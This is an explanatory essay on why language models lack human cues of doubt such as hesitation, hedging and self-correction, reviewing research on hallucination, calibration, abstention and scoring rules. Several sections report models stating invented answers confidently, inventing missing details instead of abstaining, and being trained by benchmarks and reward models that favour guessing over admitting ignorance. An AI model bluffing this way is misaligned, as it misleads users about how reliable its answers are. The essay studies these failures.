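# Why AI systems lack the human cues of doubt and error, and whether training can supply them

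## What hesitation, hedging and embarrassment tell a listener

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next short piece of text. Chat assistants are built on these models, and they often give wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A person who is unsure usually pauses, says "I think" or admits to not knowing, and one who has made a mistake usually corrects it and may blush. These signs are cues that a listener can use to tell when a speaker is in doubt or has gone wrong. Researchers have tried to train models to produce similar cues. The test of these attempts is whether a cue appears more often when the answer is likely to be wrong, and it helps to know first how well people meet that standard.

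### Answering when unsure

Much of the evidence comes from people answering quiz questions. In *On the Course of Answering Questions*, Smith and Clark (1993) asked 25 students 40 factual questions each in one-to-one conversations. The correct answers were single words, so a delay suggested trouble with memory rather than with building a sentence. Afterwards the students rated how likely they were to recognise the right answer to each question, then took a multiple-choice test. The ratings measured what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, which is a person's sense of whether an answer is in memory, whether or not they can recall it.

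The weaker the students' feeling of knowing, the more slowly they answered. But they said "I don't know" faster when the feeling was weak. This makes sense if answering is a search. Someone who has never heard of the Stanley Cup can stop at once, while someone who half remembers it keeps looking before giving up. Students with a weak feeling of knowing also said "uh" and "um" more often, ended more of their answers on a rising tone, as if asking a question, and used more hedges (wording that weakens a claim, such as "I guess").

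In *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech*, Krahmer and Swerts (2005) filmed 20 adults going through the same procedure in Dutch. On a scale from 0 to 1, the adults' feeling of knowing averaged 0.93 for answers without an "uh" or "um" and 0.81 for answers with one. The drop was larger for answers with a noticeable delay (from 0.93 to 0.75) and largest for answers with a "funny face" (from 0.91 to 0.68), a marked expression such as pressed lips with widened eyes. For non-answers the pattern reversed. The feeling of knowing averaged 0.71 when "I don't know" came with an "uh" or "um" and 0.37 when it didn't, though only nine speakers supplied data for that comparison. An "uh" or "um" therefore suggests that the speaker knows less than the words imply when it comes before an answer, but more when it comes before "I don't know".

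Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, ran three experiments to test whether listeners can read these cues. They first repeated Smith and Clark's study, which gave them recordings of people answering with known degrees of certainty. They then played the recordings to other people, who judged how well each speaker knew the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings when an answer came late or ended on a rising tone, and higher ratings when an "I don't know" came late. The speakers' own certainty had followed the same pattern.

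In the third experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that each response came after either one second or five. This is a stronger test than using natural recordings, in which a slow answer may also sound doubtful in other ways. The longer wait lowered the ratings of answers and raised the ratings of non-answers. Both effects were larger when the wait was filled with an "um" or "uh" than when it was silent.

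Krahmer and Swerts found that adult listeners were good at this as well. Adults who watched clips of other adults gave an average rating of 0.79 to speakers who were certain and 0.32 to those who were uncertain. But the clips came from the two extremes of each speaker's range, and the moderate doubt in ordinary conversation is presumably harder to read. Children of seven and eight gave weaker cues than adults, using "uh" and "um" about as often when they were certain as when they weren't. They were also worse at judging others, which suggests that people are still learning to give and read these cues well into their school years.

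### Whether "um" is a word or a symptom

Linguists call "uh" and "um" fillers because they fill what would otherwise be a silent pause. Clark and Fox Tree (2002), in *Using uh and um in spontaneous speaking*, proposed that both are ordinary English words with their own meanings, whereas an older view treats them as noise and a related one treats them as involuntary symptoms of trouble in speaking. On their account, a speaker says "uh" to announce a short delay and "um" to announce a long one. The listener infers the reason for the delay from the situation. In a quiz, the obvious reason is that the speaker is searching for the answer.

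In about 170,000 words of recorded British conversation, a further delay followed "um" 61% of the time and "uh" 29% of the time. Most of the speakers did not know they were being recorded. The gap was wider in Smith and Clark's quiz, where students who said "um" answered an average of 8.83 seconds after the question ended, compared with 2.65 seconds for those who said "uh" and 2.23 for those who said neither. If that pattern is reliable, the students had some idea, while still searching for an answer, of how long the search would take.

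Critics accept most of the timings but dispute what they mean. Corley and Stewart, reviewing the evidence in 2008, agreed that listeners are sensitive to fillers but saw little sign that speakers produce them on purpose. Schegloff (2010), in *Some other uhms*, understood the proposal to mean that fillers project an upcoming silence. Clark and Fox Tree replied in 2014, in *On thee-yuh fillers uh and um*, that they had written about delays, which include the filler itself, and that speakers can only estimate how long a delay will be. They also argued that speakers who run "the" and "uh" together, as something like "thee-yuh", must have planned the "uh" before they began "the", and that coughs and groans do not join onto words in this way.

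Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether fillers are signals or only symptoms. *Fillers as Signals* reports that in a question-and-answer task, the 2014 study's participants produced many more fillers when they responded to a human partner than when they responded to a computer, and the mere presence of another person explained only a small part of the difference. If fillers were only a symptom, their rate should not depend on who is listening. But Yılmaz, Furman and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Disfluencies and Hand Gestures as Metacognitive Cues*, found that the rate of hesitations did not change with whether the speaker could see the listener. Brennan and Williams found no support for the idea that "um" and "uh" differ in meaning to listeners.

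In *The role of fillers in listener attributions for speaker disfluency*, Barr and Seyfeddinipur (2010) had 92 students look at two abstract pictures, hear a voice describe one of them, and click on it while a computer tracked the mouse. When the description began with "um", the students moved the mouse towards a picture the speaker had not described before, more than they did when a cough or a sniffle replaced the "um". The effect depended on which picture was new to that speaker, even when the listener had already heard someone else describe the other one. Listeners therefore seem to treat "um" as information about a particular person's difficulty, though Barr and Seyfeddinipur note that the speaker need not have meant it as a signal.

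The dispute over whether "um" is a symptom or a word makes little practical difference to a listener, since a symptom can be as informative as a word. It matters more to anyone who wants to copy the cue. If "um" is a side effect of searching, it reflects how hard the search is, even if the speaker isn't trying to be honest, but if it is a word, a speaker can choose to say it even when there is no difficulty.

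### Correcting a mistake aloud

Speakers hesitate before an answer, but they correct words they have already said through self-repair, which has a regular shape. The speaker breaks off, often marks the break with "I mean", "no" or "sorry", and then says the replacement words. In "turn left at the, no, sorry, right at the church", the listener knows to replace "left" with "right" and to keep the church. Listeners identify the correction mainly from the replacement words, and the marker signals that a replacement is coming. Some repairs have no marker. One speaker in the British recordings went straight from "Mallet said" to "Mallet was", and the parallel wording was enough to show what he had changed.

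The psychologist Willem Levelt proposed that speakers catch their own errors by listening to themselves. As Yılmaz and colleagues summarise the theory, a speaker compares what they say with what they meant to say, and stops when the two do not match. Under an older rule from the phonetician Sieb Nooteboom, the speaker stops as soon as they detect any trouble. In both accounts, speakers can repair only the errors they detect. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will not stop to correct themselves after saying so, because they said what they meant to say.

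The sociologist Erving Goffman recorded a radio announcer who gave the temperature as seventy-two degrees Celsius, begged the audience's pardon, corrected the figure to seventeen, and added that seventy-two "would be a little warm". Clark and Fox Tree use the case to separate the official business of talk from the commentary that speakers add to it. Only the second figure was needed to put the facts right. By apologizing and joking, the announcer shows that he knows announcers are supposed to get this right, and that he would like the audience to go on thinking of him as someone who usually does.

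### What embarrassment adds

In *Embarrassment and Social Organization* (1956), Goffman proposed that people in company present themselves as, for example, competent or well informed, and become embarrassed when something discredits that claim. He argued that embarrassment also does some good, because the flustered person shows that the failure bothers them, which lets others expect better next time. Someone who gave wrong information and did not seem to mind would be more worrying than someone who was embarrassed.

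Later experiments gave this some support. *Signs of Appeasement* (Keltner, 1995) studied film of people who had become embarrassed in the laboratory and found a recognisable sequence lasting a few seconds, in which the eyes drop, the person tries to hold back a smile, the head turns down or away, and sometimes a hand goes to the face. Observers could tell this display from amusement and from shame. *Flustered and Faithful* (Feinberg, Willer and Keltner, 2012) found that people who showed more embarrassment while recounting an awkward episode tended to be more generous in a sharing game, and that observers were readier to trust and cooperate with people who looked embarrassed. In one experiment, an actor was told he had a perfect test score and reacted with either embarrassment or pride. Participants trusted him more when he looked embarrassed.

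So embarrassment is evidence of a person's character, since it shows that they know the norm and care about having broken it. It is very little evidence that what they say is correct. The observers were judging whether someone would treat them decently, and were not asked whether that person's next answer would be right. A display that raises trust in this way is useful to a listener only as long as the concern it shows is real.

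### Warning, repair and social cost

Hesitation, correction and embarrassment tend to occur together, but they protect a listener in different ways. In the British recordings, a man who was asked what rate he paid for some work said "um", "well" and a long "uh", apologised and said he ought to know this, and then offered "I think it's about one fifty an hour". The hesitation and the "I think" warn the listener before any harm is done, so the listener can decide to check the figure. Had he later said "no, sorry, one eighty", that repair would have helped only if it came before the listener had acted on the first number. He apologised because he expected to look bad for not knowing, and that expectation gives a speaker a reason not to invent a figure and state it flatly.

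Warning and repair can each occur without the other. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain warns the audience but never apologises, while a newspaper that prints corrections repairs errors it gave no warning of. Embarrassment differs from both because it affects the speaker. Warning can reduce it, since speakers who sound uncertain save face if their answer turns out to be wrong (Krahmer and Swerts), while those who bluffed do not.

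The claim that fear of embarrassment stops people from bluffing has less support than the rest of the argument. The embarrassment experiments measured generosity and trust, and did not test bluffing. Fear of embarrassment could well encourage bluffing, since saying "I don't know" is embarrassing too, for example in an oral exam. The effect probably depends on whether the audience thinks worse of a wrong answer or of no answer.

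### Where the human cues mislead

People hedge for reasons that have nothing to do with doubt. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of these reasons. A hedge can soften criticism, so someone who says "I think there may be a problem with your second paragraph" is often certain that there is one. It can also invite the other person to contribute, or mark a description as loose, as in "sort of purple". In the 1970s, the linguist Robin Lakoff connected hedging with the speech of people who lack power, particularly women. If that is even partly right, a listener who takes every hedge as a sign of ignorance will underrate knowledgeable people of low status.

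Wording alone doesn't show whether a speaker is hedging. "I think it's a little odd" is often a hedge, but after "So what do you think?" it may simply be the answer. Still, Paige and colleagues found that hedging varies to some degree with knowledge. When speakers told cartoon stories from memory, about a quarter of the lines contained a hedge. Speakers hedged most when the story was new to both parties and least when they told it to the same listener a second time.

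The cues also fail when a speaker is confident but wrong. In Krahmer and Swerts's quiz, adults gave 704 answers, 129 of them wrong. Their feeling of knowing averaged 0.94 for the right answers and 0.70 for the wrong ones, so plenty of wrong answers still came with a fairly strong sense of knowing. Because the cues reveal what a speaker feels, even a listener who reads them perfectly will be misled when that feeling is wrong.

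Yılmaz and colleagues tested this with 50 people and 40 general knowledge questions. Participants who hesitated more were less confident in their answers afterwards. But hesitation was unrelated to whether the answers were right, or to the feeling of knowing that participants had reported when they first saw the question. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier studies. Timing may partly explain the difference, since Krahmer and Swerts asked for the feeling of knowing after people had already tried to answer, when a difficult search could have affected the rating.

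Some features of the voice indicate accuracy better than "uh" and "um" do. *The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025) reports that how soon people began to speak, and how fast they spoke, predicted whether their memory was accurate, even after controlling for their stated confidence. *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody* (Goupil and Aucouturier, 2021) likewise distinguishes vocal traces of how sure a speaker feels from traces of whether the speaker is right. Human speech therefore seems to carry some information about error that the speaker does not put into words, but it is only a moderately good signal.

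### Training, abstention and calibration

A language model acquires its abilities in two broad stages. In the first, next-word training, a computer has the model assign a probability to each possible next word in an existing text (strictly, to each token, which is a word or a piece of one), then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the word that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Paige and colleagues point out that a model goes through this stage without interacting with anyone, whereas infants learn to interact with other people before they learn their first words.

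Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good replies, train it towards the replies people prefer when comparing pairs, or give it a numerical reward when a reply passes a test. Developers can most directly encourage or discourage replies such as "I'm not sure" at this stage.

The plainest cue a model can give is abstention, which means declining to answer because it does not know or because nobody could answer the question. Refusing a harmful request is different, since the model may know how to comply. A cautious model will also decline questions it would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-abstention.

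A model can also state its confidence in an answer, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are right. Suppose a model answers 200 questions, giving 90% confidence for 100 answers and 60% for the other 100. It is well calibrated if about 90 of the first 100 and about 60 of the second are correct. If only 70 of the first 100 are correct, it is overconfident on those answers by 20 percentage points. Suppose another model gets the same 150 questions right as the well-calibrated model, but gives 75% confidence for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, because 150 is 75% of 200, but its stated confidence would not help a listener decide which answers to check.

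## Why language models answer without these cues

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of which were wrong. ChatGPT added that the letters can mean different things, but none of the three replied that it didn't know. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination. An explanation must cover both why the model produced a wrong answer and why the wording showed so little doubt. Several causes contribute, beginning with the text that models learn from.

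### Edited text and other people's doubts

Most of that text is writing that someone edited before publishing. An encyclopedia writer may have stopped for an hour to check a date, but the reader sees only the date. Even transcripts of speech often leave out the "ums" and false starts. *Preserving Pragmatic Integrity*, a project abstract posted by the University of Surrey, hypothesizes that this cleaning encourages models to turn tentative statements into definite ones. The project would compare original and cleaned transcripts of *Roda Viva*, a Brazilian television programme with more than 700 long interviews, and measure how removing the hesitations affects a model's calibration. The abstract reports no results.

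Putting the hesitations back might not help much. Written text already contains plenty of hedges, but they reflect what the writer knew rather than what the model knows. If a historian writes that a medieval king was "probably" born in 1140, because the chronicles disagree, a model that repeats the hedge does no harm, since nobody knows better. But suppose local newspapers print councillors' dates of birth without hedges, because reporters ask the councillors. A model that learns from these articles will state any councillor's birthday just as flatly, even when it has never read about that councillor and is guessing.

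This would explain why models leave out the "ums" and hedge in the wrong places, but not why they produce a wrong date in the first place.

### How next-word training produces guesses

Language models repeat some of the false statements in their training text, but Kalai and colleagues prove that a model would produce falsehoods even if every statement it learned from were true. Their proof compares writing with the seemingly easier task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do this sorting because it assigns a probability to every statement it might write. A statement counts as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, and as an error otherwise. A model that sorts badly must also write errors.

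To make this exact, they imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are valid ones, appearing as often as they do in real text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. The cutoff is 1 divided by the number of plausible errors. Then:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of valid statements and plausible errors. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cutoff and the share of real text those statements make up.

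The factor of 2 arises as follows. An error above the cutoff makes up 1/(2E) of the sorting test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/E, over twice as much. A valid statement below the cutoff adds to the model's errors indirectly. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cutoff the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones are too few to take up much of that probability, so the rest goes to errors.

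Suppose a model has never seen a particular person's birthday but always names a date. With no information favoring any date, it gives each a probability of 1/365. That is below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as an error. This is correct for the 364 wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half of the test, so the model misclassifies half of the test. V/E is 1/364, and δ is zero because no date lies above the cutoff. The formula therefore gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or about 99.7%. This is consistent with the actual error rate of a random guess, which is wrong 364 times in 365.

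Next-word training tends to keep δ small. If a model gave too much total probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling down all their probabilities a little would improve its predictions, and training usually finds such simple improvements.

For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theory says the hallucination rate after next-word training should be at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the text are one-offs, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the one-offs themselves, but their share indicates how much the text leaves out. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So in this example, about 20 of the next 100 birthdays that come up will belong to people the model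 has never read about, and nearly all its guesses for them will be wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower the 20% only to about 19%, before subtracting any miscalibration. Country capitals appear many times in the text, and models rarely get them wrong.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not remove the problem. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a perfectly calibrated learner that memorises every answer it has seen. When asked about a person it has not seen, it says "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the text for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Like copied hedges, its abstentions follow the writers' habits.

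*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the prediction on models small enough to control completely. Miao and Kearns trained models that predict each item only from the one before it on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data went from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The share of false statements can be lower than the share of one-off facts because the theory subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Small modern networks trained on invented biographies showed the same tendency.

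Miao and Kearns then deliberately made one of these networks overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times late in training. Hallucination fell by roughly 40% because the network more often generated facts it had learned well. But the effect depended on the network's design, and late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

Worse calibration can mean fewer falsehoods, because calibration here concerns how often a model writes a statement, whereas a listener cares about how sure the model sounds. A model that said "I don't know" whenever it lacked the answer would be badly calibrated as an imitator of text, but its words would match its knowledge. This is why Kalai and colleagues do not consider hallucination inevitable after post-training.

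The theory also has gaps. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though authors and publishers mention real ones many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. They give a different explanation for mistakes in counting a word's letters, which is that models process tokens rather than letters.

### Doubt that the reader never sees

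A base model, which has been trained only to predict the next word, carries good information about how likely its answers are to be right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) asked a model each question 50 times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and grouped the answers by meaning. They took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Across trivia and mathematics questions, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the small ones. When 70% of a model's answers agreed, that shared answer was right about 70% of the time.

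A user, however, normally sees only one answer. If a model would give one date 30 times out of 50 and a different date the other 20 times, each user sees a single date, stated without any sign that the next user might get the other.

Timing doesn't reveal doubt either. The speed at which chat text appears depends on the computers running the model and how busy they are. A standard model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, whether it is recalling the capital of France or making up a birthday. The students in Smith and Clark's quiz took longer when they had to search for an answer, but a model that answers directly has no equivalent delay.

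Reasoning models are a partial exception, because they write out their working before they answer and write more of it for some questions than for others. The working often contains explicit doubts, but Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found in *AbstentionBench* that these frequently fail to reach the final answer. They tested 20 models, now old, on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer as written. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram when the owner has not mentioned the dog's weight. They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained from answering 24% less on average and often invented the missing information. When one of them had more room to reason, its accuracy rose while its abstention rate stayed level or fell.

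Showing users the model's working would not fully solve this. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the working as abstentions, they caught more of the unanswerable questions but also flagged more of the answerable ones. The effect was strongest in a model trained to write "Wait" and criticise itself, and doubts expressed out of habit give the reader little information.

Reasoning can also erase a model's doubt. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tracks the probability that models assign to their final answer as they reason through questions about images. That probability rose at almost the same rate for wrong answers as for right ones. By the end, the answer looks nearly certain because all the reasoning before it points that way. By contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were underconfident, because their 50 attempts at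 a problem often disagreed even when the most common answer was right. The two results are compatible, since a single chain of reasoning can end in near certainty while several chains reach different answers.

### A default of "can't answer"

The 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* investigated what determines whether Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. It traced how features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, influence one another. One group of features pushes the model towards saying that it can't answer, and is active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan's, activates other features that suppress this group, and the model answers. An unknown name, Michael Batkin, leaves the group active. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name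 features, the model made up an answer about Batkin.

The same thing can happen without any interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers' explanation is that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model could not supply a correct title. People make a similar mistake when they recognise a name and assume they know the answer.

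This would help explain why the riskiest questions concern things a model half knows. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can say so, whereas a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

The circuit evidence is detailed, but it comes from one model and a handful of prompts, and the researchers said their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A misfiring default also doesn't explain every failure. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models distinguish internally between solvable and unsolvable problems, yet often fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. In those cases the internal signal is correct, and the failure occurs somewhere between that signal and the reply.

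### What human raters prefer

Post-training determines much of how a reply sounds, and for years human preferences have been one of its main inputs. The best-known study of their effect on hedging, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), is now mostly of historical interest. It tested nine models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. Most of its 49 prompts asked the model to express how certain it was. On average, 20% of the replies contained an expression of certainty, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a hedge. The confident replies were more accurate than the hedged ones, but they were still wrong almost half the time. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 32% for hedged replies and 25% for blind guessing.

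To find the source, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same models. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, versions without preference training hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and versions with it did the reverse. They then tested an openly available reward model, a program trained on human comparisons to score replies in place of human raters during training. They gave it replies to questions about capital cities and varied the opening words. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86.

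In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, raters also slightly favored replies without hedges. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the replies they rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also a little more common in the rejected replies. Raters liked plain statements best and hedges least. The small gap is weak evidence by itself, since the hedged replies may have been worse in other ways. The reward-model test is more convincing because it changed only the wording, although it covered only one reward model.

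A preference for plain statements can mislead readers, who tend to take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues had 25 people decide whether to rely on an AI helper's answers to hard questions about capital cities. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that began with something like "I'm certain". In an interactive version of the game, new participants got feedback after each of 50 rounds, and the helper gave five wrong answers with confident wording during the first 20. The wording was fully reliable in the later rounds, but participants still made the right decision only 86% of the time. That figure recovered to 98% in a group that had instead seen five needlessly hedged answers.

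Later work confirms that post-training makes models overconfident. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint that preceded their *Nature* paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reproduce OpenAI's charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains it on numerical rewards, and clearly less so afterwards.

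*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training. Accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 13. Formatting the question as a chat between a user and an assistant widened the gap by almost 3 more.

They also found that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared as the user's suggestion. They showed each model a question with an answer already filled in and asked how confident it was that the answer was right. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage and 27 when they chose from a scale running from "very low" to "very high".

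Studies disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the version trained only on example replies were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. They explain that training on examples penalizes overconfidence because it still scores the model on the probability it gives to the next word, whereas preference training has no such penalty. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025), however, traces overconfidence to training on example replies and finds it whichever set of examples the developers used. The two studies measured confidence differently, the first from repeated answers and the second on multiple-choice questions, and a comparison within one family of models can't settle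 which stage is responsible.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' review cites two accounts from 2025 of how preference training might make models overconfident. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident replies whether or not they are correct. Xiao and colleagues described a "preference collapse", in which a model puts nearly all its probability on the preferred answer and little on others that might be right.

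However, preference training does not always make models less willing to admit ignorance. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy of the models after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during training on examples and then on preferences. The main exception was questions with missing context, where abstention dropped sharply after training on examples, perhaps because few of the examples were like this. Post-training can thus make a model's probabilities overconfident while teaching it to say "I don't know" more often in its replies, which are all that users see.

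### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a fixed scoring method. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". On 1,000 questions where a model has a 10% chance of guessing each answer correctly, it would score zero if it always abstained, but about 100 points if it always guessed, while giving about 900 false answers.

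Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model believes. Some answer must have at least a small chance of being right, so its expected score is above zero, and abstaining is never the best choice. But if a wrong answer loses one point, the 10% guess earns 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, and the model does better to abstain. In general, with a penalty of L points, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

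The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on 63.2%. The more accurate model is o4-mini, but with a one-point penalty for each error, it would score −56 per 100 questions, against −5 for GPT-5-mini.

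Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards, as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". These included multiple-choice science exams, competition mathematics, Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions) and SWE-bench, where a model has to repair real software. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help with the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a hallucination.

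The survey is small and covers public leaderboards, whereas what a model learns depends on the rewards its developers use in training. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed link is that developers use evaluation scores to choose data, methods and finished models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same argument about overconfidence, saying it will persist as long as standard evaluations leave out calibration.

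Tülu 3 provides more direct evidence. In its last training stage, the model earned rewards for answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the model abstained less after this stage. They suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers affected how it handled questions that have no such answer, as we would expect from the proof.

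### No lasting cost for a mistake

Students bluff in exams too, and some exams discourage it by taking marks off for wrong answers. But people spend most of their lives outside exams. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone who kept making up birthdays would soon be embarrassed, and that such experiences teach people the value of admitting doubt. A chatbot normally has no such experience. Its internal numbers stay the same after a conversation, and the next user doesn't know about the mistake. The company may lose customers, but that affects future models only if the company changes how it trains them.

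This is an argument by analogy, and the claim about people is uncertain, since embarrassment may encourage bluffing as well as prevent it. It is also unclear what a social penalty would add to an ordinary one, since taking points off for errors in training already discourages them.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, with the same average penalty for a wrong answer. One copy would be penalized immediately. The other would repeatedly answer the same simulated listener, which would remember its mistakes and rely on it less in later rounds. The researchers would then compare how well each copy's hedges matched its errors on new questions. If the two did equally well, the lasting social consequences would add nothing to an immediate penalty.

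### What developers can change

The training text is the hardest of these causes to fix. It is enormous, and developers would have to add hedges wherever the finished model would lack knowledge, but they can't tell where that is until they have trained it. They can do more about rare facts, for example by letting a model search the web. But some facts aren't in any source, so there will always be questions a model can't answer.

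A developer could easily change how a model displays doubt, for example by training it to include doubts from its reasoning in its final answer. The benefit would depend on whether those doubts mark real errors, and in some models many of them don't. Adjusting the circuit that controls whether a model answers is also promising, but researchers understand that circuit in too few cases to do this reliably. As for the social consequences of being wrong, nobody has shown that models lack anything beyond a penalty for wrong answers.

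Developers have the most direct control over preferences and scoring. They can easily check a reward model by giving it the same answers with and without a hedge, as Zhou and colleagues did. If the hedge lowers the score even when the answer is wrong, the reward trains the model not to express doubt. Raising the score of every hedge would be no better, because the model would then hedge everything.

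Public leaderboards are harder to change because many organisations would have to agree, but a company can penalise errors in its own training without waiting for them. However, a model trained to admit doubt will look worse on any leaderboard that counts only right answers. GPT-5-mini, for example, scored lower than o4-mini on accuracy largely because it abstained so often, and it scored slightly higher when both models were told to guess.

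## Choosing a cue that listeners read correctly

A developer could have a model show doubt by hedging, stating a probability, saying "I don't know" or asking the user for missing information. A model that speaks could also pause or say "um". Each cue takes the listener some time or effort, and listeners don't always interpret it as the developer intended.

### What people believe without a cue

People tend to believe a model's answers too readily when nothing marks the doubtful ones. In online experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues, 301 people in the United States each judged a language model's answers to 40 questions, ranging from high-school to professional level. Participants consistently overestimated how likely the model's standard answers were to be right (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think the models know the calibration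 gap. The discrimination gap is the difference between how well people and models can tell right answers from wrong ones.

Style makes this worse. Participants in the same study had more confidence in longer explanations, even when the answers were no more accurate. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* summarises a study in which users rated an eloquent system that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Some participants always checked the answers and others never did. A hedge may therefore be less effective in a long, friendly reply.

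Steyvers and colleagues then matched the wording of the answers to the model's internal confidence. Each answer began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence rose and fell with the wording. According to Steyvers, such changes narrow both gaps, so people get better at judging the model's accuracy and picking out its mistakes.

That result depends on having a good signal to put into words. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compares two ways of placing hedges in a joint task between people and an AI partner. In one, the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to hedge every wrong turn and no right ones. People accepted 34% of the wrong turns, down from 59% without hedges. They accepted 74% of the right turns, compared with 79% without hedges, a difference that could be due to chance.

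In the other version, the model hedged when its probabilities were spread over several possibilities, which happened on 29 wrong turns and 13 right ones. Acceptance dropped by about 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong turns and by about 18 points across all right turns, but neither drop was statistically significant. The test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. But if people become as wary of right answers as of wrong ones, the hedges have only made them more suspicious in general.

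### Words or numbers

A hedge is short but imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people express doubt, cites studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Listeners also took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. The usual explanation is that people expect speakers to soften bad news.

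A stated probability is clear only if people agree on what it measures. The review cites evidence that people prefer to receive uncertainty as numbers, though they prefer to express it in words. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed eight chatbot users designs for displaying confidence. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because percentages seemed more exact. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One woman took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several people switched between meanings during their interview.

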